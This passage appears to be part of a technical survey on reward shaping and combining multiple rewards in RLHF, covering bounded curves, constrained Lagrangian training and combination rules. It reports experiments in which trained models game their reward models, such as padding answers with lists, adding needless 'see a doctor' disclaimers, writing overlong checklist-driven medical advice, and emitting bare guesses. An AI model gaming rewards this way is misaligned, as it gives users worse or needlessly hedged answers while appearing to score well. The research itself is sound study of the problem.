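$$p(\text{good})=\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

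where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's score. Only the difference counts, so it doesn't matter that the reward scale has no natural zero.

The aim is a model that writes what the reference policy would write if someone threw away the bad responses. Each response should then have a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(\text{good})$. Training with a KL penalty leads to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$ for a reward $u$, so with $\beta=1$ the reward has to be

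$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}).$$

With several aspects, the response should be good on all of them. If the judgments on different aspects are independent for any given response, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sigma(r_i-r_{\text{ref},i})=\log\prod_{i=1}^{K}\sigma(r_i-r_{\text{ref},i})=K\log D.$$

$D$ is the composite desirability, and $\sigma(r_i-r_{\text{ref},i})$ is the desirability of aspect $i$. Adding the bent scores therefore ranks responses exactly as a geometric mean of the desirabilities would. Each desirability is 0.5 at the reference score and approaches 1 as the score rises. It never reaches 0, so there is no dead zone.

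Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two aspects, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both responses have the same total raw score. Multiplying each response's two chances gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed scores favour the first by a factor of 1.8 when $\beta=1$.

The curve also removes most of the reward for improving a response that is already good. Raising the chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely under raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely under bent ones. When $x$ is very negative, $\log\sigma(x)$ is close to $x$, so the bent score falls without limit, but no faster than the raw score. Low scores matter more than in a raw sum only because high scores on other aspects can no longer offset them.

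### The comparison with a weighted sum

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. Two reward models of 220 million parameters scored helpfulness and harmlessness, using Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. The control was a weighted sum of the raw scores, with the weight on helpfulness tuned between 0.1 and 0.9. They repeated the training with many KL penalties to compare models at the same KL distance from the reference policy. A larger reward model that took no part in the training judged the responses. A response won if it beat the reference policy's median on both aspects.

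The bent scores gave a higher win rate than the weighted sum at every distance from the reference policy. Close to that policy, where a model has hardly begun to exploit its reward, Wang and colleagues attributed the lead to the conjunctive effect. They found a similar lead in best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 191 draws. Further from the reference policy, the weighted sum's win rate fell and the gap became large. By contrast, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance.

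The weighted sum also did worse in one respect than either aspect alone. The model pushed its harmlessness score very high, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness reward model harder to keep its helpfulness score up too. When Wang and colleagues trained models on one raw score at a time, the models learned to write lists to score well on helpfulness and to recommend seeing a doctor, therapist or lawyer to score well on harmlessness. Both shortcuts were much rarer with the transformed scores.

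The judge is the weak point of the two-aspect result. It was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shares any bias the raters had. Wang and colleagues also used a prompted PaLM 2 model as a judge, which confirmed the advantage for single aspects. The test also favors the bent sum because it counts success on both aspects, which the bent sum is designed to achieve, but tuning the control's weight on the same test makes the comparison less unfair.

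The position of the curve mattered as much as its shape. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues usually set the reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ separately for each prompt, at the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores. When they used the same curve with $r_{\text{ref}}=0$ for all prompts, the model did worse than with raw scores. If the reference score is too low, the curve flattens before the response is good, and if it is too high, the curve is almost a straight line. Subtracting the reference score without applying the curve made no difference.

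### One reward, trained for longer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a single reward in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, so their results concern the shape of the score curve, not how to combine aspects. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its responses with those of the starting model. With raw scores, the win rate rose at first, then collapsed once the reward passed about 6. A fixed ceiling on the reward and a stronger KL penalty each reduced the decline.

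From this they drew two design principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), averages the probability of beating each of $M$ responses from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big).$$

One reference response worked about as well as ten, but leaving the reference out made the results much worse, as in Wang and colleagues' test.

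The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The last column uses whichever checkpoint had the highest win rate on separate test prompts.

| Reward | After a full epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
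| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR kept the model from getting worse, including in a second epoch, but did not produce a better model than the others at their best. A developer who stopped training on raw scores at the right moment would have done equally well, but finding that moment takes a measure other than the reward. The model trained on raw scores also collapsed to an extreme degree. When asked for slides on chip design, it wrote nonsense about "captivating cosmic threads".

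Clipping failed completely here, even though a fixed ceiling had helped. It probably failed because the clipping limits followed the running mean. As the model's scores rose, the ceiling rose too, so there was no fixed score above which further increases stopped earning reward.

The log-sigmoid curve did much better than raw scores but still ended below the starting model, which is the main evidence against Wang and colleagues' curve. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues used the same weak KL penalty for every method and did not compare models at equal KL distance. This favours PAR because a sigmoid never rises by more than 0.25 per point of raw score, so the same penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the sigmoid as to the raw score. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum can have the same effect, and it finished only four points behind PAR without flattening the score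 curve. But it declined in the second epoch, so scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A steeper penalty for low scores

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, start from two familiar faults of weighted sums: high scores can hide a dangerously low one, and gains on satisfactory aspects keep paying. They borrowed a remedy from economics, where the Inada conditions describe someone for whom the first piece of bread is worth a great deal and each further piece is worth less. Their curve has a threshold $\tau$:

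$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-g}-1}{1-g} & r>\tau\\[6pt] b\,(r-\tau) & r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

A larger $b$ makes the penalty below the threshold steeper, and a larger $g$ flattens the curve above it. At $g=1$ the upper part becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$, which has no upper limit but rises slowly. The value for a score 100 points above the threshold is only about twice the value for a score 10 points above it.

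They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same Anthropic data and applied the curve only to the harmlessness score. The control model was trained on the sum of the two raw scores. After trying 24 settings, they chose $b=2$, $g=1$ and $\tau=0$. A larger Gemma model then compared the responses. On harmlessness, the model trained with the curve won 34% of the comparisons, lost 11% and tied the rest, while helpfulness stayed about the same. The control had learned some odd habits, such as adding that it was not a doctor and could not give medical advice when asked about hot dog toppings.

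Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the two halves of the curve separately. In the table, 0.5 means equal to the control, and ties count as half a win.

| Harmlessness curve | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper below, flatter above | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Steeper below only | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Flatter above only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Straight line, shifted by a constant (three runs) | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.63 |

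The last row comes from their full grid of settings. With $b=1$ and $g=0$, the curve only subtracts a constant from the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Yet helpfulness varied by 0.12 among those three runs, while the reported standard errors are about 0.01. Those errors account for the sampling of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. The gap between the first two rows is therefore too small to interpret.

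The drop to 0.27 is too large to dismiss in this way. Flattening the harmlessness score should have left the model freer to be helpful, but the model became evasive. So this experiment does not support the flat part of the curve. Its evidence for the steep part is also ambiguous, because doubling the slope below the threshold resembles doubling the weight on harmlessness. The control's weights were not tuned, unlike those in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so a sum with weights of 2 and 1 might have done equally well.

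### Which part of the curve helps

The next table shows how much reward each curve adds for one more point of raw score, at different distances from the reference score or threshold.

| Curve | 4 below | 2 below | 2 above | 4 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard cap at the threshold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| PAR (one reference) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
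| Inada ($b=2$, $g=1$) | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

All the bent curves flatten at the top, but PAR also flattens at the bottom, so improving a very poor response raises its score only slightly. Suppose that on every prompt one model has a 40% chance of writing a good response, while another has a 90% chance on half the prompts and a 10% chance on the rest. PAR gives the second model the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4. The log-sigmoid curve gives the first model the higher average, −0.92 against −1.20, because it penalizes very poor responses so heavily. A designer who cares most about the worst responses should therefore hesitate to copy PAR just because it was more stable.

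Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of the bounds in a sum with many aspects, in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write, with a second model judging each response against 31 or 32 criteria. The judge's raw score on a criterion is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so its magnitude grows with the judge's confidence. One very confident verdict can therefore outweigh several others, even if all the criteria have equal weight.

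Their method finds a typical low score and a typical high score within each group of responses, clips all scores to that range, and then averages them. The table gives WritingBench results averaged over three training runs. On this benchmark, a separate model grades the writing from 10 to 100.

| Scores in the average | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
| Raw | 45.8 |
| Sigmoid | 48.5 |
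| Clipped | 52.2 |

The runs differed only in the curve, and each method's average varied by less than half a point between its runs. The fixed sigmoid did worse, probably because it flattened too early. In tests on existing responses, between 57% and 94% of its scores were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so the combined score was little more than a count of the criteria passed.

Fan and colleagues then tested the upper and lower limits separately, but only by checking how well the scores ranked existing responses. Of 1,964 groups, the upper limit alone ordered 1,004 exactly right, and both limits together ordered 1,007. The lower limit alone brought no consistent gain over raw scores, so the improvement came from the upper limit. Like the clipping that failed for Fu and colleagues, this upper limit shifts with the model's scores. It keeps one criterion from dominating the others but doesn't set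 a level at which a response is good enough. Fan and colleagues graded only the final models, so their results don't show whether performance had peaked earlier in training on raw scores.

Evidence from single rewards is less favourable to caps. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a hard cap in methods that steer a model while it generates text. The cap reduced reward hacking but erased the differences between acceptable and excellent responses, and the results were sometimes worse than with the original reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried five clipping ranges on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was between 52% and 58%, compared with 58% without clipping. The training already included a KL penalty and other measures to keep it stable, which may be why clipping did not help.

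The curves also seem to work without unlimited penalties for low scores. In *LongR* (2026), a study of reasoning over long documents, the reward had an upper limit of 1 and usually no lower limit. Adding a lower limit of −1 raised the average test score slightly, from 36.2 to 37.0.

### Steadier training

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's success to its effect on PPO's critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward. PPO updates the policy based on the difference between the actual and predicted reward. Large rewards are harder to predict, and poor predictions make the updates erratic. The critic's errors were indeed smaller and steadier with PAR.

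Their mathematics adds less support than it seems to. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. But their experiments used $\gamma=1$, which makes this limit infinite. A second theorem shows that the sigmoid has the lowest variance among rewards that equal the same preference probability on average, but it doesn't compare the sigmoid with the raw score or any other curve.

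The collapse disappeared when they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, and this is stronger evidence. With GRPO, PAR was only slightly better than raw scores, and only late in training. PAR's apparent protection against a flawed reward may therefore have partly been protection against an unstable algorithm. This can't explain Wang and colleagues' best-of-$n$ results, which involved no training, or Fan and colleagues' gains with GRPO.

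GRPO can also undo a soft curve. Two responses that are 4 and 6 points above the reference get PAR scores of 0.982 and 0.998. If they make up the whole group, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1, the same as raw scores would. When aspect scores are summed, a soft curve still helps as long as the responses differ on some other aspect, because the flattened aspect adds little to the difference between their totals.

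### Bounded scores that still go wrong

Some scores need a lower limit as well as a cap. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes training that gives a bonus only if a response's likelihood under a reference model falls within a range. Without the lower limit, the model followed many more of the checkable instructions, but response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 and average length rose from 485 to 780. Of these versions, only the full range improved both quality and instruction-following.

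Yuan and colleagues found crowding out even though all three of their scores were bounded between 0 and 1. With the scores weighted equally, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics tests had fallen from 55.9% to 37.5% by the end of training. The same weighting improved a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the reward. Shifting weight from aspects that had stopped improving because they were already high to those that lagged behind raised Qwen's accuracy to 60.7%. This reweighting resembles a flattening curve, but it responds to the average over many responses instead of the score of each one.

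A similar failure occurs with medical advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge marked each criterion on a checklist as passed or failed, and the reward was the weighted share passed. After training, Qwen3-4B met 32.1% of such criteria on a medical test, up from 26.6%. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which measure whether the response gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

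A bounded curve could not have helped here, because a pass-or-fail score has no intermediate values to flatten. Each extra piece of easy advice met a new criterion and so earned that criterion's full share of the reward. When training instead required groups of the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, to be met together, the model recovered about a third of what it had lost.

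## Language-model experiments with thresholds and constraints

A bounded curve limits how much an aspect can contribute, but the designer still has to choose the weights. In Xiong and Singh's method, the designer instead sets a level for each aspect, and training adjusts the weights.

### Finding the point where a reward stops working

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used this approach against over-optimization. The proxy point is their term for the reward level beyond which more reward means lower true quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely the model's words and phrasing match the line a person wrote. The intent score is 1 if both lines have the same purpose, such as asking or informing, and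 0 otherwise.

Human ratings would have cost too much, so Moskovitz and colleagues defined true quality as an average of six other automatic measures. They looked for a combination that falls when a model over-optimizes either reward. The experiment therefore tests a remedy for over-optimization but can't show how common the problem is.

To find the proxy points, they trained five models on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and plotted quality against reward. Both curves rose and then fell. But the two peaks are not the right pair of targets, because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose two rewards largely measure the same thing, and quality peaks when their sum is 1. If training on either one raises the other half as fast, quality peaks when the trained reward reaches 0.67. A model that reaches 0.67 on both has a total of 1.33, well past the best point.

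Moskovitz and colleagues therefore plotted the results of all ten runs against both rewards, fitted a surface to them and took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. This gave targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Models trained toward these joint targets did better than models trained toward the peaks found for each reward separately.

### Weights that move during training

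The training procedure multiplies each constrained aspect by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of responses, it compares the aspect's average score $v$ with the required level $\theta$ and updates the multiplier $\mu$:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta(\theta-v)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose a model should be as helpful as possible while its safety score averages at least 0.8. The reward is helpfulness plus $\mu$ times safety, $\mu$ starts at 1 and $\eta$ is 2. Response X scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, and response Y scores 0.5 and 0.8.

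| Update | Average safety | New multiplier | Reward of X | Reward of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.55 | 1.54 |

The first two updates make training favour the safer response. By the third, average safety exceeds the required level, so the multiplier falls and training favours X again. If the average stays above the level for long enough, the multiplier reaches zero and safety no longer affects training. At any moment the reward is still a weighted sum, and only average safety has to meet the level, so individual responses can be unsafe.

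*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that the multiplier moved the same way in a real model, rising while the model's harmfulness exceeded its limit and falling once harmfulness was below it. Raising the limit made the model more helpful and more harmful.

Training may keep swinging back and forth like this instead of settling. The standard guarantee covers only the average of all the policies that training passes through, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that nobody can average the parameters of a large model in this way. It replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, whose size the designer has to choose. The penalty applies only when the average passes its limit, like an "at most" goal in goal programming. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*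 (2026) instead modifies the updates to get a guarantee for the final policy. Instability is also a practical problem. One Lagrangian method collapsed in a 2026 test of combination rules.

### Levels against fixed weights

Moskovitz and colleagues tried four ways of using the proxy points.

| Instruction | How training follows it |
|---|---|
| Reach at least the proxy points | Stay as close as possible to the reference policy, with moving weights on the rewards |
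| Hit the proxy points exactly | The same, but a weight can become negative and push a reward down |
| Don't exceed the proxy points | Maximize the weighted sum, with moving weights that hold each reward below its limit |
| Come close to the proxy points | Minimize the squared distances from them, with fixed weights |

The first two versions gave the highest quality. Both reverse the usual arrangement by minimizing the model's KL divergence from the reference policy and treating the rewards only as levels to reach. "Exactly" did slightly better than "at least", perhaps because "at least" let the intent score drift past its proxy point. The third version was less stable.

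The control was a weighted sum with a KL penalty. Its weights were the best from ten runs, the same number used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. When training ran three times as long, the "exactly" version also held up better than the weighted sum, whose weights had been tuned for the original length.

The squared-distance version aimed for the same two levels but did worse than the first two versions, so the levels alone don't explain the gain. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that the gain comes from adjusting the weights during training.

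The ten preliminary runs took 8 to 10 hours each on one high-end processor and required repeated measurements of true quality. To save time, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the levels within a single run of about 20 hours. The program kept three pairs of levels, trained the model toward each pair, measured the quality and replaced the worst pair with a new guess. The search worked well, but it had to start near the untrained model's scores, or it proposed pairs the model couldn't reach. Only a small range of pairs was possible, so the first guesses had a fair chance of including a good one.

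When BLEU, another measure of overlap, was added as a third reward, the search again beat tuned fixed weights, using one-third of the total training steps. This test is easier than a real one because BLEU is also one of the six measures that defined true quality.

### The same method with a learned reward model

METEOR compares a response with a human-written answer, whereas most chatbot training relies on a reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the "exactly" version with reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to measure true quality. They estimated the proxy point in several preliminary runs and chose the most cautious estimate.

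Training held the reward near the chosen level, but the gold score kept changing. Policies with the same average reward can differ greatly in quality. Minimizing the KL divergence should in principle select one of these policies, but only if training converges, and in this test it didn't. Response length varied unpredictably, more than with any other method tested.

This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. Dai and colleagues ran it as a baseline for their own method, and they changed how it bounds the multipliers because their training had few updates. They also used only one reward, so the moving weights had no balance between aspects to improve.

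Their own method penalizes tokens that would hardly ever appear in the reward model's training data, rather than limiting the reward. In three runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons for responses without such tokens, but on only 58% to 62% for responses with them. With the penalty, the gold score kept rising through training. As in the search for EGFR drugs, the useful limit was on how far an output could stray from the data used to build the score.

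### Thresholds during generation

A developer can also apply thresholds while the model writes, without retraining it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) draws on Simon's idea of satisficing to propose SITAlign, which maximizes one aspect while keeping the others above their thresholds. Different users can have different thresholds.

To check that a threshold makes sense, the researchers generated 20 responses per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored their harmlessness with a reward model. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90% of the responses above −12 to be harmless. This makes −12 a usable cut-off, but about one in ten responses above it is still harmful, which may be too many when the risk is serious.

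SITAlign writes a response one token at a time:

1. It takes ten likely candidates for the next token.
2. For each candidate $z$, it estimates the final score $Q_i(z)$ on each aspect $i$ by having a model complete the response and scoring the result.
3. It calculates the multipliers $\lambda_i$ from an approximate formula, because a full search at every token would take too long. The main aspect always has a multiplier of 1.
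4. It draws the next token with probability proportional to
$$\pi_{\text{base}}(z)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i Q_i(z)\Big),$$
where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

This is expensive if done literally. With one completion per candidate, a 200-token response needs 2,000 completions for each aspect.

The paper bounds how far the result can move from the reference policy:

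$$D_{\text{KL}}\le\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{T}{\beta}\Big)\Lambda\, r_{\max}.$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $\Lambda$ the largest possible size of the multipliers, $r_{\max}$ the highest possible score and $\alpha$ a second penalty strength, used to train the models that complete the responses. If everything except $T$ equals 1, the bound for 200 tokens is 201. This bound is too loose to offer much protection, because a divergence of 3.0 is enough to remove every failing response when 5% pass. Two other bounds limit the loss from the approximations, but they apply to a total that mixes the main score with the constraints, so they don't guarantee that the response meets its thresholds.

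The experiments compared SITAlign with MOD, which also steers a model as it writes but maximizes a weighted combination of rewards. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model. On prompts that test safety, SITAlign won or tied on helpfulness more often than MOD did, by a margin of 22.3%, but MOD did better on harmlessness.

The two methods therefore made different trade-offs, and a smaller weight on harmlessness might have given MOD the same trade-off as SITAlign. The required level was also modest, since SITAlign had to win or tie against the baseline model on harmlessness in only half the comparisons. Raising the threshold improved harmlessness slightly at first and then not at all, while helpfulness fell. The paper leaves whether thresholds reduce over-optimization to future work.

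### When training ignores a threshold

GRPO's standardization within each group can interfere with the multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining the aspects. The first, called scalarizing rewards, adds the weighted scores and then standardizes the total. The second, called scalarizing advantages, standardizes each aspect before adding, as GDPO does.

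If the multiplier of aspect $k$ is $\lambda_k$, scalarizing rewards gives it an effective weight of

$$\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that aspect's scores in the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the total. Suppose one response in a group of 16 breaks a safety rule, and half of the responses succeed at the task. The standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.50, so with equal multipliers, safety gets only half the weight of success. The rarer the violations, the smaller their weight. Scalarizing advantages removes this effect.

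Girgis and colleagues attribute much of the problem to $\sigma_S$, which changes whenever any multiplier changes. But $\sigma_S$ rescales every aspect equally within a group, so it can alter the aspects' relative weights only across a batch, where each group has its own $\sigma_S$.

They tested both versions on a driving benchmark, using a 3-billion-parameter model first trained to imitate human drivers. The benchmark score multiplies pass-or-fail safety checks by an average of progress, comfort and similar aspects. In the constrained versions, the model had to pass each of three safety checks 99% of the time. The last column shows how far the planned path was from the human driver's. No version rewarded closeness to that path.

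| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 2.5 |
| Equal fixed weights, scalarized rewards | 0.445 | 0.347 | 9.1 |
| Tuned fixed weights, scalarized advantages | 0.623 | 0.385 | 3.5 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 6.9 |
| Constraints, scalarized rewards | 0.743 | 0.436 | 3.3 |
| Constraints, scalarized advantages | 0.774 | 0.516 | 3.4 |

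With scalarized rewards, the model never reached 99% on staying within the drivable area, even though the multiplier for that check was close to its maximum. Progress along the route kept improving while its weight was almost zero. With scalarized advantages, the drivable-area check improved within about 1,000 training steps. When collisions later became more common, the collision multiplier rose and the drivable-area multiplier fell.

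The distortion can also make a constraint too strict. In a simple grid world where an agent was allowed to step on lava in 1% of cases, scalarized rewards pushed the rate to nearly zero, and the agent reached its goal less reliably.

Training on the benchmark score made the model worse at the benchmark. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to multiplying the checks together, since one failed check makes the product zero however well the model does on the others. Constraints avoid this problem. They also worked with PPO, and the resulting model scored 0.737 on real scenes and 0.536 on synthetic ones, the best synthetic result of any trained model. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots, has since adopted separate standardization from Girgis and colleagues.

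### Too low, too high or out of reach

Small errors in a threshold can affect quality. Moskovitz and colleagues repeated their "exactly" version with both thresholds 10% lower, and again with both 10% higher. With the lower thresholds, quality rose faster at first but leveled off sooner. The higher thresholds pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality fell.

A low threshold, like a modest goal in goal programming, can lead to a policy that another policy beats on one aspect and matches on the rest. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy beats it in this way. Suppose a designer maximizes helpfulness subject to a minimum safety level and has three policies to choose from.

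| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With a minimum safety score of 0.4, P and Q tie, and training may end at P although Q is safer and just as helpful. A minimum of 0.6 rules out P, and a minimum of 0.95 rules out everything. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding results like P, which is that each threshold be at least as high as a value taken from a ranked list of expected scores. This condition applies to measured scores, so if a score stops tracking quality at 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 may produce a result that is Pareto-optimal by those scores but worse in practice.

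Girgis and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model to solve school mathematics problems as briefly as possible while meeting a required rate of correct answers. They set that rate for each model according to what it could achieve. Their comparisons included GDPO, which used no such constraint.

| Model size | Required in training | Correct on test problems | GDPO on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
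| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 62.9% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 76.8% |

The constraint kept the models from sacrificing correctness for brevity, most clearly in the largest model, where GDPO's answers were half as long. The smallest model would probably never have reached a threshold of 95%. The multiplier for an unreachable threshold keeps rising, and because the method makes all the weights add up to 1, the other weights shrink. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other constraints can then stall completely.

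### Whether a threshold still holds after training

All three models met their requirement on the training problems but missed it on the test problems by 4 to 10 percentage points. The driving model also fell short of 99% on all three constrained checks in new scenes, and it scored only 83% on staying in the drivable area in the synthetic ones. A designer who needs a certain level of performance in use therefore has to require a higher level in training, or hold out some problems and adjust the threshold until the model meets the requirement on those.

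Another weakness of a threshold on a reward model's score is that the meaning of the score can change. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* calls choosing a threshold "not particularly challenging in practice", since GPT-4 or human judges can show which scores are acceptable. But they judge only the responses the model gives at that time. Suppose 90% of responses scoring above −12 are harmless, and optimizing for helpfulness then triples the ratio of harmful to harmless responses among them. Only 75% of the responses that meet the same threshold are now harmless.

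The designer can detect this by periodically having people or an independent model judge new responses near the threshold during training. If the share of acceptable responses has changed, the designer can move the threshold. Moskovitz and colleagues' single-run search automates something similar, but it also needs a measure of true quality. Rule-based requirements such as "99% of answers must be whole numbers" are easier to maintain because their meaning stays the same throughout training, while the meaning of "an average score of at least −12" may change.

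## Language-model experiments on the combination rule

Constrained training still adds the scores together, but with weights that change during training. A designer can also replace the sum with a minimum, a product or a gate. Li and colleagues compared these rules on the same task in October 2026. They used two aspects whose scores were already bounded, so any difference had to come from the rule.

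### Correct and under 200 tokens

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with responses cut off at 512 tokens. A response scored 1 for correctness if its final answer was right, and 1 for brevity if it was shorter than 200 tokens. The table gives the total reward for each possible outcome.

| Rule | Neither | Short but wrong | Correct but long | Correct and short |
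|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gating | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

When every score is 0 or 1, the minimum, the product and the geometric mean give the same result. The third row is therefore a direct test of composite desirability with pass-or-fail aspects.

The next table shows how Qwen3-4B did on 1,498 new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts.

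| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

The nine-token responses are guesses that give a boxed number with no working. Four quite different rules all led to these guesses, and only gating avoided them. The untrained model's low score is partly due to the cut-off, since its average length of 497 tokens suggests that most of its responses ended before they reached an answer.

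The equal sum and the minimum failed for different reasons. Under the equal sum, guessing gets the highest reward. The collapsed model's responses are all short and 21% are correct, so its average reward is 0.60, while the model trained with gating would average only 0.57. Under the minimum, the collapsed model averages 0.21 and the gating model would average 0.33, so training got stuck at a policy that scores poorly on the reward it was trained to maximize.

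### Why a sum favours the easier aspect

Li and colleagues explain why the sum fails with a simple mathematical model of one prompt. The language model can choose a brief strategy, a careful strategy or a useless one that earns nothing. The brief strategy always earns the brevity score and is correct with probability $\eta$. The careful strategy gives a correct and short answer with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it gives a correct but long answer with probability $\rho$.

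With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the careful strategy is correct 91% of the time and the brief one 10% of the time. Yet the equal sum gives them average rewards of 0.505 and 0.55. If $f$ is the combination rule, the brief strategy's lead is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big],$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the reward for satisfying one aspect and $f(0,0)$ the reward for satisfying none. The lead exists because brevity is certain and correctness isn't.

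Their theorem covers every rule that treats the aspects alike, never lowers the reward when another aspect is satisfied, and gives more reward for one satisfied aspect than for none. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1, GRPO's average update leads to the brief strategy from any starting point, though this can take a long time. In one simulation, the model began by choosing the careful strategy 45% of the time and the brief one 5%. The careful strategy gained at first, but after about 10,000 updates the brief one had reached 99%.

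The theorem does not cover the minimum, because the minimum gives no reward for satisfying one aspect alone. Both strategies then receive an average reward of $\eta$, so the rule favours neither, and the one that is more common at the start should become dominant.

One remedy for dead zones would make the theorem apply to the geometric mean again. If a designer replaces zero scores with 0.01, as Kuhn's software allows, satisfying neither aspect gives 0.01 and satisfying one gives 0.1. The theorem requires only that one easy success score higher than none.

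### Why the minimum failed too

The minimum probably failed because its reward was too rare at the start. Only 0.3% of the untrained model's responses were both correct and short. If these were spread evenly over the problems, about 2% of groups of eight responses would contain one. In all other groups, every response would earn zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

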